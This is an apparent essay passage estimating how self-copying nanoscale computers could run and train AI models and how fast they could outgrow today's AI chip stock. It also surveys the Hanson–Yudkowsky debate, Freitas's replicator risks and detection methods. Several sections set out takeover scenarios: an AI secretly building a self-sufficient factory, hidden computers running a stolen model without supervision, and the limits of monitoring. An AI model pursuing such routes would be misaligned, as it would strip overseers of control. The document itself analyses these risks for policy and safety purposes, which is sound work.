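1. The layer's input, a list of 100,000 numbers, enters along one edge of the sheet. Each device receives 1,000 of them and passes them down its column, which means sending 8,000 bits.
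2. Each device multiplies these numbers by its million parameters and adds up the results. This takes about two million operations, or nearly nine seconds at 230,000 per second.
3. The devices in each row add their results together by passing 1,000 running totals along the row. At two bytes each, every device sends another 16,000 bits.
4. The finished totals move to the next sheet and become its input.

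Producing one token requires sending about two million bundles of data, or three gigabytes. If the devices were packed into a block, each would spend only about a tenth of a second per layer sending data, and computing would take far longer than communicating. But the layers have to be computed in order, so with 100 layers, one token would take about 15 minutes and an answer of 1,000 tokens about ten days. Real models also use earlier parts of the text, which adds more messages.

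Spreading each copy over more devices would make it faster, up to a point. If each device held only 10 kilobytes, a copy would need 100 million devices and produce a token in about 20 seconds. Spreading it much more thinly would make it slower again, because the numbers would have to pass through too many devices.

The block could therefore run ten million copies, but each would take over five hours to write 1,000 tokens. This would be useful for work that splits into many separate questions, but much less so for a single line of reasoning in which each token depends on the ones before.

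A cloud would be far slower, taking about two and a half days per token with either layout at the 12 bits per second estimated earlier for each device in a crowded liquid.

### Training across slow links

Training usually runs many copies of a model at once. Each copy processes different text and computes how its parameters should change, and then the copies combine their changes. The ordinary method combines them after every step, which requires very fast links.

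Newer methods let each copy of the model train by itself for many steps before it shares the total change. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard and colleagues at Google, 2025) describes a method that also sends the changes in parts, uses fewer bits for each number and keeps training while the data travel. With models of up to 4 billion parameters, it needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and got similar quality. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a much larger test, in which participants who joined over ordinary internet connections trained a model of 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens and compressed the changes they exchanged more than a hundredfold.

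These results show that training can work even when the links between copies of the model are slow. But each participant had powerful chips with fast connections between them, so the results don't show that a million weak devices could train a model. The methods reduce traffic between copies, but weak devices would also have to exchange data constantly within each copy.

Training also has a serial part, because each update starts from the result of the last. With the faster layout, a pass through the model takes 20 seconds and working out the changes takes about twice as long, so each update takes about a minute. If training needs 100,000 updates, they would take about 70 days, not counting the time to combine the changes.

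More copies would shorten this only if they reduced the number of updates. In one minute, ten million copies could process about two billion tokens. Developers generally use at most tens of millions of tokens per update, because larger batches bring little extra learning. At that batch size, about 98 percent of the block would contribute almost nothing. That share could train other models, but the first model would not be ready any sooner.

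### Faulty and corrupted devices

If the block's 10¹⁵ devices lasted ten years on average, three million would fail every second. A model copy that used a million devices would lose one about every five minutes, so it would need spares that held the same parameters.

Small errors in memory are cheap to correct. Sandberg notes that correcting a bit needs to release no more heat than the Landauer limit, which is about 35,000 times less than the energy for one instruction at Drexler's efficiency. Wrong results cost more, since several devices have to do the same work and compare answers. Suppose each device is wrong once in 1,000 tasks, independently of the others. If three devices vote, the chance that at least two are wrong is

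**3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 in a million**

where p is one in 1,000. The vote makes errors over 300 times rarer but uses three times as many devices, so it cuts the usable share to a third. It doesn't help if all three devices inherited the same fault from the machine that built them.

Corrupted devices are harder to deal with because they may cooperate. If a tenth of the devices always give the same false answer and the population forms voting groups at random, a group of three gets the wrong answer nearly 3 percent of the time. Reducing the error rate to below one in a million requires groups of 23. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that devices with no trusted leader and no way to sign their messages can reach reliable agreement only if fewer than a third of them are corrupted.

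Devices that adapt their own programs might also become unreliable without an outside attacker. Herrmann describes an experiment in which robots learned to signal to each other where food was. When food was limited, some learned to send misleading signals, and the group did worse.

Some tasks avoid most of this overhead because checking an answer is much easier than finding it. If a device reports the key to a code, one reliable processor can try the key. The population then needs extra devices only to make sure no device has missed or withheld the right answer.

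### Which tasks tolerate poor links

Searches in which each possibility can be tested independently are the easiest tasks to share. Each device receives a range of possibilities and reports only if it finds a match. If testing a key takes 1,000 instructions, the block could try every 80-bit key in about two months. A cloud with the same number of devices and the same power could do it almost as fast, once every device had received the instructions.

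Even this kind of task can be too large. A 128-bit key would take the block nearly 50 trillion years. Herrmann makes the same point about early DNA computing, in which even trillions of molecules could not cover large search spaces.

| Task | What devices exchange | What limits the block | Usable share of the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent search | Instructions and rare results | Number of possibilities | Nearly all |
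| Many copies of an AI model | Thousands of bits per device for each layer, mostly with neighbours | Time per token | Most, if there are enough separate questions |
| Training one AI model | The same traffic, plus changes to the parameters | Updates that have to happen in order | About 2 percent at current batch sizes |
| One chain of dependent steps | Each result, before the next step | Speed of a single device | One device in 10¹⁵ |

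All these shares are calculated for a packed block, with no allowance for faults. A cloud would keep its value in the top rows of the table but lose most of it in the lower rows, where devices have to exchange data continually.

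## Estimates of total growth under different assumptions

A population that starts from one reference device would need 52 doublings to reach 10²¹ instructions per second, the rate Drexler calculated for a compact parallel computer. At 1,000 seconds per doubling, that would take about 14 hours. Less efficient computers and a small usable share of their capacity would add only about ten hours, but could raise the power needed from 100 kilowatts, enough for about 80 American homes, to 50 times the world's energy supply.

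Reaching the target of 10²¹ instructions per second would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ devices, each running at 230,000 instructions per second. Together they would weigh 13 kilograms and fill a little over four litres. One device could multiply to that number in 52 doublings, since 2⁵² is about 4.5 × 10¹⁵.

### Changing one factor at a time

Each row of the table changes one factor from this base case, except the last, which combines two changes. Every input is either calculated from a design or assumed, and the times apply only if nothing interrupts the doubling.

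| Case | Doublings | Time at 1,000 seconds each | Time at one day each | Time at one month each | Mass | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 52 | 14 hours | 52 days | 4.3 years | 13 kg | 100 kW |
| Start from a gram of devices | 14 | 4 hours | 14 days | 1.1 years | 13 kg | 100 kW |
| 1,000 picowatts per device | 47 | 13 hours | 47 days | 3.9 years | 300 g | 100 kW |
| Hundredfold saving from nearly reversible logic | 45 | 13 hours | 45 days | 3.8 years | 130 g | 1 kW |
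| Efficiency of 2026 AI chips | 65 | 18 hours | 65 days | 5.4 years | 130 tonnes | 1 GW |
| Usable share of one in a million | 72 | 20 hours | 72 days | 6 years | 13,000 tonnes | 100 GW |
| AI-chip efficiency and a usable share of one in a million | 85 | 24 hours | 85 days | 7.1 years | 130 million tonnes | 10¹⁵ W |

Starting from a gram of devices instead of a single device skips 38 doublings, because a gram contains over 300 billion devices. If the number of devices doubles every month, a single device would need more than three years to produce a gram.

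For a given amount of useful computing, giving each device more power reduces the number of devices needed but not the total power, because each device computes more but also uses more power. The total falls only if the devices become more efficient or a larger share of their computing is usable.

### What sets the date and what sets the power

Rearranging the formula for usable capacity gives the time needed to reach a target:

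**time = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ (starting number × operations per device × usable share))**

The power needed at the target is

**power = target ÷ (operations per joule × usable share)**

If the devices are ten times less efficient than estimated, or the usable share is ten times smaller, reaching the target takes 3.3 more doublings (55 minutes at 1,000 seconds each) and ten times the power. If the doubling time is ten times longer, reaching the target takes ten times as long, but the finished computer draws the same power.

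Exponential growth therefore makes up for inefficiency quickly, but someone still has to supply the extra energy and remove the heat. The last row of the table assumes ten billion times less useful computing per joule than the base case, but needs only 33 more doublings. The doubling time makes a larger difference. At the 100 seconds per doubling that Freitas assumed, 52 doublings would take an hour and a half, but they would take about 52 years at Forethought's estimate of about a year per doubling for robot factories.

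Efficiency and the usable share of operations matter most once the population reaches the thermal ceiling of about 10¹⁶ watts. Devices that use 23 picowatts each would reach it after 88 doublings, whatever their efficiency. If they were only as efficient as AI chips, they would then perform 10²⁸ operations per second. If just a millionth of those operations were usable, a population heating the whole planet would do only ten times as much useful work as the target of 10²¹ operations per second.

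### Where the table is too optimistic

The growth times in the 1,000-second column require more power than the devices use for computing. With only 23 picowatts, a reference device needs 3.6 hours to copy itself, so 52 doublings would take nearly eight days instead of 14 hours. To copy itself in 1,000 seconds, each device would need about 300 picowatts. During the last doubling, the population would then give off about 650 kilowatts, more than six times what the finished computer uses.

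If the devices were as efficient as 2026 AI chips, the last doubling would need about 6.5 gigawatts of power, because the population would have to build 65 tonnes of devices in 17 minutes. A population that doubled more slowly would spread the same energy over a longer time. With a doubling time of one day, the last doubling in the base case would need only about 7.5 kilowatts.

The usable share, which the table holds fixed, may also fall as the population grows. By Amdahl's law, useful output on a job with a serial fraction of one in a million can never exceed 2.3 × 10¹¹ instructions per second, so no number of doublings would bring it to 10²¹. More devices make up for a low usable share only if the task can grow with the population.

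### Today's stock of AI computing

The AI industry already has much more computing power than the target of 10²¹, if one instruction counts as one operation on an AI chip. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. About 16 million of the 20 million were probably in operation, since data centres take time to install new chips.

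By Nvidia's specification, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so the chips sold had a raw capacity of about 4 × 10²² operations per second. The target is one-fortieth of that. At the end of 2025, xAI's two Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, had the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s, slightly more than the target. OpenAI had over three times as much capacity.

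This amount of computing is still very useful. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, a company with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. The target would be enough for about half as many.

To equal the whole stock of 20 million chips, the population would need about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ devices, with a mass of 520 kilograms. Starting from one device, this would take 57 doublings, or 16 hours at 1,000 seconds each. At Drexler's efficiency, the devices would use about four megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that running all the existing chips at full power would take about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak electricity demand of New York State. That estimate includes cooling, networking and other equipment, which together use more power than the chips. The devices would need similar equipment, which the four-megawatt figure excludes.

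The industry's computing power is growing too. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had doubled every seven months since 2022. Its newer estimate, based on growth since 2024, is a doubling every nine months. The computing power sold grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT sharply increased demand for chips, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since then.

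Both doubling times describe new capacity. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate. The stock tripled in 2025. A November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, which also means doubling about every nine months.

The self-copying devices would therefore have to overtake a moving target. If the devices double every T months and the industry every W months, one device catches up after

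**time in months = 57 ÷ (1/T − 1/W)**

If the devices doubled every month and the industry's computing power doubled every nine months, the devices would catch up in about 5.4 years, compared with 4.8 years if the industry did not grow. If the devices doubled every six months, catching up would take about 86 years instead of 29. Devices that took nine months or longer to double would never catch up unless the industry's growth slowed.

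### Instructions and operations

These comparisons are rough because they treat an instruction and an AI-chip operation as equal. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, which are multiplications and additions of numbers that can take only 256 values. An AI chip performs thousands of these at once under shared control, which suits the large tables of numbers in an AI model. An instruction on Drexler's general-purpose processor can also compare values or jump to another part of a program.

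One processor instruction could be equivalent to many arithmetic operations or to a fraction of one, depending on the hardware. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the result to a running total needs roughly 1,000 logic gates. Drexler's benchmark processor has a million gates, which could instead form about 1,000 such circuits. Together they would do about 2,000 operations in the time of one instruction, for roughly the same energy. But a very simple processor without a multiplication circuit might need about 30 instructions for one multiplication.

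Under the first assumption, devices would match the computing power of the world's AI chips after 46 doublings and use about two kilowatts. Under the second, they would need 62 doublings and 120 megawatts. At 1,000 seconds per doubling, this would take about 13 hours under the first assumption and 17 under the second, even though the power differs by a factor of 60,000.

Peak operations are also a poor guide to usable capacity. Epoch AI acknowledges that real performance can differ from the specification, and has developed another index that includes memory and communication between chips. On that index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Better memory and links can therefore make useful computing grow faster than raw capacity, although neither figure measures how well a block of tiny devices would run an AI model.

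Epoch AI's count also leaves out ordinary processors in phones, personal computers and servers, so devices that matched all the AI chips would not necessarily match the world's total computing power.

### Projections for the chip industry

Most forecasts of computing growth concern an industry that builds chips in factories. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written to support a scenario of rapid AI progress, models bottlenecks in the supply chain. It predicts that the world's AI computing power will grow tenfold from March 2025 to December 2027, reaching 100 million H100-equivalents. Growth has so far been slightly faster. The forecast implies about 19 million at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI's figure is 20 million. If Epoch AI's figure grew 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 135 million at the end of 2027.

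Some forecasts count chips instead of H100-equivalents, so they don't account for improvements in individual chips. A New York Times article quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* estimated that there were about 20 million AI chips in July 2026 and forecast about 200 million by the end of 2028.

So far, growth in AI computing has depended mostly on using more power. OpenAI's computing roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while its power capacity tripled, so its computing per watt rose by only about a third each year. Growth has also depended heavily on spending more money. Epoch AI reports that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their purchase cost doubled every 13 months.

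If the whole industry's computing grew 2.6-fold a year and its efficiency improved as fast as OpenAI's, its power use would nearly double every year. After about ten years it would use as much energy as the world now produces, and after about 19 it would reach the 10¹⁶-watt ceiling. The industry would probably run short of money first. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching a trillion dollars a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output, and Epoch AI thinks growth at recent rates could continue only if AI greatly accelerated the economy.

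An older projection puts the energy limit much further away. According to Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021), living things do about a million times as much computing as artificial devices, if their chemical activity counts as computation. The article describes a paper that extrapolates the growth of artificial computing. Another Centauri Dreams page summarises the paper as finding that artificial computing would need more power than the biosphere in roughly a century. The projection treats energy as a limit, but it extrapolates from past trends in chips and does not model self-copying machines.

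### Projections for self-copying factories

Forethought allows the doubling time to shorten as robots become cheaper to make. It expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and later ones never take less than a week, the number of robots would grow a billionfold (30 doublings) in about 2.5 to 10 years. At a constant doubling time of one year, the same growth would take 30 years.

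Forethought describes this acceleration without accounting for resource limits. Its projection counts robots rather than computing power, so converting it to computing power would require estimates of how many chips the robots could make and how efficient the chips would be.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* accounts for dependencies between industries by using American input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. It assumes that robots and computers have replaced workers. For each industry, it calculates how long the machines and buildings would take to produce enough to replace themselves, including everything their suppliers need. The slowest necessary industry, which could be chip-making, limits how fast the whole economy can grow.

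Molecular factories would avoid this bottleneck if they could make both computers and more factories. Open Philanthropy's list of Drexler's figures includes building a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) and doubling the stock of production equipment in the same time. At that speed, a single factory could make the base case's 13 kilograms of reference devices in about a day and a half without copying itself.

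A one-kilogram factory would need 60 days to make the 520 kilograms of devices required to match the computing power of the world's AI chips. If the factory and its copies first spent 25 hours replicating, nine doublings would produce 512 factories, which together could make nearly all the devices in another 2.8 hours.

Factory-made computers could also be much lighter, because a power line and a cooling system would let their processors run at full speed. A trillion of Drexler's benchmark processors could perform 10²¹ instructions per second and would together have a mass of a tenth of a gram. That is a tiny part of one hour's production, so reaching the target would depend mostly on building the first factory and supplying its products with about 100 kilowatts. Drexler's figures cover production speed, computing efficiency and the cooling of a single machine, but not the time needed to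 build a power supply for a much larger population or the share of the computing that one task could use.

### Projections on the scale of a star

Some writers expect growth to continue beyond the Earth. Sandberg argues that competition for resources gives a civilisation a reason to keep expanding its information processing until it has used all the available space and resources. This argument doesn't give a doubling time.

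In *Matrioshka Brains*, Bradbury (1999) proposes computers built as shells around a star and considers limits on their power, size and materials. He argues that nanotechnology makes such computers feasible, though he names waste heat and radiation as obstacles.

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Reference devices that used all of it would together have about two-thirds of the Moon's mass and perform about 4 × 10⁴² instructions per second. The formula alone gives an implausibly short time of 34 hours for one device to produce them, through 124 doublings of 1,000 seconds each.

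This leaves out the time devices need to travel. For a ball of devices as wide as the Earth's orbit to double in volume every 1,000 seconds, its surface would have to expand at about 35,000 kilometres per second, more than a tenth of the speed of light. At 30 kilometres per second, roughly the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, devices would take about two months to travel from the Sun to the Earth's orbit, however fast they could copy themselves.

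## What fast growth in computing would mean for catastrophic risk

Fast-growing computing would be most dangerous if it let one group, or one AI system, get far ahead before anyone else could respond. Freitas expects that monitoring could reveal any biosphere-threatening replicators in time to act. But devices with as much raw computing capacity as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 might weigh half a tonne and use four megawatts, so they would be much easier to hide than those replicators.

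### Why a short lead might matter

Yudkowsky wrote *Total Nano Domination* as part of a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) later collected their posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. In the essay, Yudkowsky asks why no company or country has pulled away from all the others by using computers to design better computers. He answers that they depend on trade. A team that writes better software still buys its chips from a chip maker and its electricity from a power company, and it can't improve either. A molecular factory that could copy itself and build solar cells would need neither supplier. Its owner could put every improvement back into the factory and keep the gains.

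Yudkowsky then imagines a hundred groups working on self-copying machines, one of which succeeds a week before the rest. If every group's machines double at the same rate, the leader has more than each rival by a factor of

**2^(lead ÷ doubling time)**

A week's lead gives a 128-fold advantage in computing power if doubling takes a day, but only about 18 percent if it takes a month. At 1,000 seconds per doubling, the leader would reach limits on heat, materials or transport before the week was over. Rivals could then catch up, unless the leader had used the week to stop them.

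Self-replicating machines alone would not let a group control the world, as Yudkowsky himself points out. The group would also need weapons or a means of surveillance, which someone would have to design. Self-replication would also probably arrive gradually, with machines making 25, 50, 90 and then 99 percent of their own parts. By the time one country had machines that could get their raw materials from the environment, others would have machines that used prepared feedstock, and existing nuclear missiles would still deter an attack.

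Yudkowsky accepts that nanotechnology could arrive gradually, without giving anyone a sudden advantage, mainly because design and debugging would stay hard even after manufacturing became easy. He is less confident that governments would stay calm if their intelligence services reported that a rival was a year away from self-copying machines.

The lead matters more in the second half of the essay, where many countries already have nanotechnology and are racing to run *uploads*, which are computer emulations of human brains. In Yudkowsky's example, the first working uploads think 10,000 times as fast as people, so they do about a year of research in an hour. If they use that hour to make themselves ten times faster, they do about ten years of research in the next hour. Even without further speed-up, a lead of one day would amount to 27 years of research. But if uploads arrived while computers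 were still slow, they might run at a hundredth of human speed and give nobody an advantage.

Yudkowsky uses this story to argue that races become less stable as the competitors depend less on each other, though he doesn't expect events to follow it. A modern computer sent back to 1950 would probably not let its owner take over the world, because no factory of the time could make another. A molecular factory with a library of designs might, because it could make more factories.

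### How much computing the race would need

Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether his scenario assumed a factory that could make everything on site with little loss of efficiency, double in much less than a day, and soon run more uploads than all its rivals together. Yudkowsky replied that the amount of material was not the main point. He guessed that a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity would run more uploads than there were human researchers to compete with.

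That guess is reasonable if Drexler's efficiency figure is right. A megawatt would then provide 10²² instructions per second. The range given earlier for a computer equivalent to the brain was 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ operations per second. If an upload needs that much, a megawatt could run 1,000 to 100,000 uploads at 10,000 times human speed. Emulating a brain in detail could take much more computing power. At the efficiency of 2026 AI chips, a megawatt would run at most ten uploads at that speed.

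The processors would also have to be fast. Yudkowsky says that neurons fire about 100 times per second at most, so an upload running 10,000 times faster has to take one such step every microsecond. The one-cubic-micrometre reference device needs about four microseconds for a single instruction, so it would be too slow however many copies existed. Drexler's benchmark processor could carry out about 1,000 operations in each step, but it needs far more power than the reference device receives. The upload race therefore requires well-cooled computers from a factory, because a drifting population of weak devices could run many slow minds at best.

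### Hanson's case for interdependence

Hanson doubts that any group would become so self-sufficient. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), he argues that people who write about the future underestimate how much modern wealth depends on specialisation and trade. Isolated regions have grown more slowly than connected ones. He estimates that manufacturing accounts for about 15 percent of economic output, and manufacturing equipment for about 5 percent. Nanotechnology by itself would make only the equipment cheap. To make the rest cheap, a factory would have to handle quality control, waste and errors without people, which Hanson thought would require far better AI than existed in 1999. AI has improved greatly since then, so this part of his objection is now weaker.

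Full automation would not necessarily make production local. In the debate, Hanson noted that a large plant can often process materials more cheaply than many small ones, and that different groups could each automate one stage and ship parts to each other. Yudkowsky answered that computers usually do hard calculations on their own chips instead of sending them to distant specialised machines. That example is weaker now, because people run the largest AI models in distant data centres with specialised chips.

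Hanson takes the possibility of a sudden advantage seriously, though he considers milder outcomes more likely. His *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* describes increasingly radical outcomes, the last of which is a small factory that can copy itself in much less than a year. He writes that this could give the first company or military power to achieve it a "large and sudden, and hence destabilizing, cost advantage". The size of the advantage would depend on how expensive production had been just before, and its suddenness would depend on the copying time, the group's lead, and whether anyone already had designs for useful products.

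Hanson also warns that talk of a decisive race can help to start one. If each side believes the other wants total victory, both have reason to keep secrets and refuse to cooperate. Yudkowsky thinks that with nanotechnology, sharing could probably prevent one group from dominating, but that with AI, one more discovery might let a project take over even after years of sharing. The two writers therefore agree more about nanotechnology than about AI. Both expect a lead to matter only if copying is fast and useful designs are ready.

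### Two days or 20 months

Yudkowsky says Freitas calculated that some replicators could spread through the Earth in two days, and he uses this figure to show how little time a week's lead would leave. The abstract of Freitas's paper gives 20 months for replicators to consume the biosphere. Yudkowsky doesn't say which calculation he means, but the two-day figure probably comes from a different scenario in the same paper, in which solar-powered dust fills the air and blocks the sunlight.

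Freitas assumes a particle with a radius of 275 nanometres, much of it a graphite shield against ultraviolet light. It builds itself from gases in the air and copies itself every 2,750 seconds. The sky is completely dark when the particles' combined cross-section equals the surface area of the Earth. Starting from one particle, continuous replication reaches that point after

**time = copying time × ln(4R² / r²)**

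where R is the Earth's radius and r is the particle's. The logarithm is about 63, so the answer is 2.0 days. Discrete replication would take nearly three.

The two figures differ because they describe different events. The dust would weigh about 3.7 × 10¹¹ kilograms, over 13,000 times less than the living matter that the replicators in the 20-month case would consume. It would also run on sunlight, whereas waste heat would slow those replicators.

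The two-day figure leaves out the time the machines would need to spread on the wind, which is about a month from a single site. By Freitas's formula, spreading in two days would require about 170 evenly spaced release sites, so an accident in one laboratory would not darken the whole sky within Yudkowsky's week.

### Whether AI or nanotechnology comes first

The race argument changes if advanced AI arrives before nanotechnology. Forethought expects this order because thinking tasks are easier to automate than physical ones. AI research involves a narrower range of tasks, which are done entirely on computers, and people leave records of how they do them. Developers can also run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as they have trained it, whereas building millions of robots takes years.

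In Forethought's sequence, AI systems first direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. Fully automatic robot factories come next, then nanotechnology. Forethought also allows that AI could develop nanotechnology quickly, without waiting for the robot factories.

Events so far fit the first part of this order. AI systems already do useful research work, while the best mechanosynthesis experiments place carbon atoms one pair at a time. If the order holds, self-copying devices would be a product of powerful AI, and much of the danger from AI would arise before those devices exist.

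Nanotechnology could still make that danger worse. Forethought expects industrial growth to speed up AI progress by supplying more energy and computing. It also notes that many of the ways AI might overthrow humanity involve controlling new physical infrastructure. Yudkowsky's point about trade also applies here. An AI system in a data centre depends on people for chips, repairs and electricity, all of which they can withhold. If the system controlled a factory that made its own computers and solar cells, people would lose much of their power over it.

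Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI could build such a factory in secret. Hanson argued that secrecy would be harder if manufacturing was spread over many suppliers. Yudkowsky thought a smart enough AI could order a few proteins by post and use ribosomes, the machines that make proteins in cells, as its first molecular factories. Hanson objected that this assumes a week-old program would know enough to turn some proteins into an industry stronger than the rest of the world's.

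The laboratory record supports Hanson's doubt about speed. Researchers still have to check calculated reactions by experiment, so an AI would probably have to run many tests before it had a working factory, though it might hide them among ordinary orders.

### What more computing would add

Computing power adds to catastrophic risk only if someone has dangerous software to run on it. In *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky expects someone to use brute force on nanocomputers to create an "unFriendly" AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with human welfare. With cheap computing, a developer who doesn't know how to design a mind might still find one by trying enormous numbers of possibilities.

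Trying every possible program would not work, because each extra bit in a program's length doubles the number to test. Suppose a developer's computing grew from 10²¹ instructions per second to 10³², the thermal ceiling at Drexler's efficiency. The developer could then search programs only about 37 bits longer in the same time, less than the length of five letters of text.

Methods that learn from each attempt do much better than those that don't. AI developers have made rapid progress by training larger models with more computing, often without understanding in detail how the models work. This is some evidence for Yudkowsky's expectation. But developers also needed better algorithms and huge collections of data, which nanocomputers would not directly supply.

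Yudkowsky thinks the value of extra computing depends on the software. He says he would not fear Cyc, a long-running project to write down common-sense knowledge for computers, even if it ran on a machine the size of the Moon. For an AI that already improves itself slowly, he suggests, only as a possibility, that 10,000 times as much computing would make the improvement ten times as fast. If the same pattern held from the AI chips of 2025 to the thermal ceiling, computing would grow about 2.5 billion-fold and the AI would improve about 220 times as fast. That speedup is much smaller than the growth in computing, but it could still be dangerous.

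He also suggests a threshold, by analogy with a pile of uranium. Each neutron behaves the same way however large the pile is, but in a large enough pile it sets off more than one further neutron on average, which starts a chain reaction. Similarly, an AI whose improvements had been dying out might reach a point where each improvement led to more than one other. Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists or how much computing it would take to reach it.

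The risk also depends on how powerful each device is and how well the devices are linked. Yudkowsky notes that four chimpanzees do not equal one human, and that a thousand scientists who talk to each other do not equal one mind that has read everything they have. Weak, poorly linked devices would mostly add capacity for separate tasks, so they would be better suited to running huge numbers of existing AI models than to producing one much more capable mind.

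### What monitoring could detect

Freitas concludes that careful monitoring would give early warning in every scenario he examined. Replicators growing on the seabed, for example, would warm the water above them. He estimates that instruments could detect them worldwide once their total mass reached 20,000 tonnes, before they had used a billionth of the ocean's carbon. Replicators living on bare rock would need about 2.6 years to equal the mass of all living things, and people could find them by testing soil.

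The airborne dust would leave much less time. Satellites can detect a 1 percent drop in sunlight, but this drop would come only 3.5 hours before complete darkness. Freitas thinks improved versions of the dust counters used in chip factories might detect the particles at less than a hundred-millionth of their final mass. At the same copying speed, that would give at least 14 hours of warning.

Freitas proposes defending against the dust with 4.4 × 10²² small flying robots that would not copy themselves. Each would carry a piece of a net with holes 460 nanometres wide. A million launch sites would each release 88 kilograms of robots, and the net would sweep the whole atmosphere in about 24 hours. This is longer than either warning time, so the sky could still go dark for a while. But the dust could then grow only at a constant rate and would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the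 air, so the defenders could catch up.

A deliberate attacker might let replicators multiply quietly and then have them stop copying and start destroying. Freitas argues that defenders have the advantage in the first phase because they can prepare in advance, don't need to copy themselves, and can break a machine more easily than an attacker can build one. They can hold the attackers' numbers steady if

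**defenders' mass ≥ attackers' mass × (time to find and disable one ÷ copying time)**

If the attackers copied themselves every 100 seconds and defenders took 10 seconds to deal with each one, defenders with a tenth of the attackers' mass would be enough to stop them. Finding the attackers is the hard part. Freitas estimates that visiting every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth once a year would take 10²¹ monitoring robots and about 10 gigawatts of power.

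All these defences require the defenders to already have nanotechnology as good as the attackers'. In Yudkowsky's race, one group gets nanotechnology first, so nobody else can build the net or the monitors.

### Computers too small to notice

Freitas was looking for replicators that would consume a large part of the natural world. A population that only computes could be far smaller:

| Population | Mass | Power | Basis |
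|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ instructions per second | 13 kg | 100 kW | Calculated at Drexler's efficiency |
| Equal to all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | 520 kg | 4 MW | Calculated at Drexler's efficiency |
| A thousand times all those chips | 520 tonnes | 4 GW | Calculated at Drexler's efficiency |
| Seabed replicators at the detection threshold | 20,000 tonnes | 2 million MW | Freitas's estimate |
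| Airborne dust that dims sunlight by 1 percent | 3.7 million tonnes | Sunlight | Freitas's estimate |

The first two populations would be housed in buildings that look ordinary from space. Robots that inspect living cells would also miss them, because the devices could sit in a tank and use purchased feedstock. Investigators would have to look for unusual purchases, electricity use or network traffic, or rely on someone who knew about the project.

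Less efficient devices would be easier to find because they would give off more heat. At the efficiency of 2026 AI chips, even the smallest population in the table would use a gigawatt of power. Fast copying would also give off extra heat. Monitoring systems could rely less on heat as the technology improved.

A computer that is easy to hide would not necessarily give its owner a decisive advantage. The 13-kilogram population would have much less raw capacity than the AI industry already has, though it might still be dangerous if it ran a stolen AI model without supervision. A thousand times the industry's 2025 capacity would require four gigawatts of power, which would be hard to hide from a power company or an infrared satellite.

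### Policy, and factories that cannot run wild

In 2000, Freitas made three main recommendations:

- An immediate international moratorium on building *artificial life* in non-biological hardware, by which he means machines that find their own food and copy themselves. Software simulations could continue.
- Constant infrared monitoring of the Earth's surface by satellite, to find and investigate new hot spots.
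- A long-term research programme on defences, leading eventually to direct sampling of land, sea and air for replicators.

He also points to safer designs such as the *broadcast architecture*, in which replicators get their instructions from an outside transmitter, as the Merkle–Freitas assembler does. Switching off the transmitter would stop the growth, but computers the replicators had already built might keep running their own programs.

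Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a fellow advocate of molecular manufacturing, later argued that such manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators, only immobile factories that depend on prepared feedstock. If so, developers would lose little by accepting Freitas's moratorium. But the moratorium would not cover these factories, which Yudkowsky's race argument requires.

Molecular factories therefore reduce the risk of an accident much more than the risk of deliberate misuse. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix still list a fast arms race leading to global war, oppressive worldwide government and "radically enhanced intelligences" among the dangers of molecular manufacturing. They think some form of international regulation may be necessary. To cover computing as well as weapons, regulators would have to know who owned molecular factories and what those factories made. A rule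 that banned only replicators in the wild would not cover a few hundred kilograms of computers in a basement.
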